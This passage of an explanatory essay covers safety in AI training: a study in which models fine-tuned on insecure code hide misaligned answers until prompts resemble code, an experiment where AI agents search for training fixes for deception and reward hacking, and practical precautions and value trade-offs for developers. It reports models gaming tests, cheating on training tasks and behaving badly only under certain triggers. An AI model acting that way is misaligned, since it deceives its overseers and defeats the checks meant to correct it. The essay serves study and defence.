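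Worse, misconduct can disappear from ordinary tests but remain elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure computer code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the instructions asked for an answer in a format that resembled code. Inoculated models had a similar weakness, and instructions that resembled the inoculation could trigger misconduct even if they meant the opposite. The problem shrank but didn't vanish when the model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Most prompts a coding agent receives resemble its training, so the conditions that trigger misconduct may be its normal working conditions.

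### Using a search to find the remedies

Chen and colleagues' study suggests that selection can also help correct the failures it produces. For each of ten common failures, including deception and reward hacking, they had five AI agents look for better training methods for up to 48 hours. To test a method, an agent trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. Agents could also see what the others had tried. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

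They also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that these ideas covered, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. If the original model had been honest 40% of the time, the agents would have raised this to 91% and the researchers to 52%.

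The contest was uneven, because people had a single attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods and so partly reflects luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents also worked on failures that somebody already knew how to measure. When the agents had only one safety test to improve, the resulting method didn't carry over to other tests. This is the usual problem with proxies, and it would be much harder to notice for a failure that had no second test. The attack on Hugging Face was a kind of failure that few people had thought to test for.

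### What the limits exclude and who chooses them

Every limit on a search can exclude good strategies along with bad ones. Suppose ordinary cleaners follow the skirting boards first only one time in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose that route at most one time in 1,000, however much dust it collected. A rule against editing tests also stops an agent from repairing a test that is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it.

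Strict limits are hard to justify in a board game, because the rules define winning exactly and a strange move hurts nobody. They make more sense for an agent whose strategies take effect before anyone can review them.

Designers also have to decide which values become constraints, which only add to the score and which the objective leaves out. Chen and colleagues made general ability the constraint and safety the score, so a method that made a model far more honest but clearly worse at maths would have lost automatically. They had good reason, since it is easy to make a model safe by making it useless. But a hospital that wanted an assistant to talk to patients might sensibly make safety the constraint and general ability the score.

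An insurer could bar its pricing rule from using customers' names, but the rule might still charge Muslim customers more on average because of where they live. It could instead require equal average prices for each group, but then two drivers with the same car, record and address might pay different amounts. Engineers have no special authority to choose between these constraints, and the company has an interest in the outcome. Customers and regulators should have a say before the search runs, because a value affects the search only if someone writes it into the objective or the constraints.

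Involving them takes time, and they may disagree. They may also choose badly, so the constraints need review as people learn from the results. These difficulties don't justify leaving the choice to whoever writes the scoring code.

### What a careful designer should now do

Some precautions are now well known, cost little compared with a large training run and rule out almost no good strategies. A professional developer has no good excuse for omitting them.

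The most basic safeguard is to keep the answers and the scoring code where candidates can't reach them. Developers should also check that training tasks are possible, try to cheat on them before training, and watch for new cheats during training. A hack agent, which is an AI agent that searches for cheats, makes this practical even for a very large training run, and a developer that never looked for an exploit can't claim that it was impossible to find.

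If a system must never do something, the designer should use a constraint instead of a penalty, and where possible a physical or technical barrier instead of an instruction. The designer should keep at least one safety test out of the search. Some tests should also resemble the training tasks, because a model can misbehave on those and behave well everywhere else. Someone should investigate any sudden jump in scores and examine the winning strategy before it can affect other people. If the system invents strategies while it works, nobody can examine them in advance, so the developer should restrict what it can access.

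The case for the other methods is less settled. Inoculation prompting takes little effort, and a developer that can't remove every opportunity to cheat should at least try it, though a good result on ordinary tests wouldn't prove it had worked. Quantilizers and one-step rewards can reduce performance a lot, and the evidence for them comes mostly from small experiments. A developer could reasonably decide against them for a system that only makes suggestions, but would need a better reason if the system could do serious harm before anyone could stop it.
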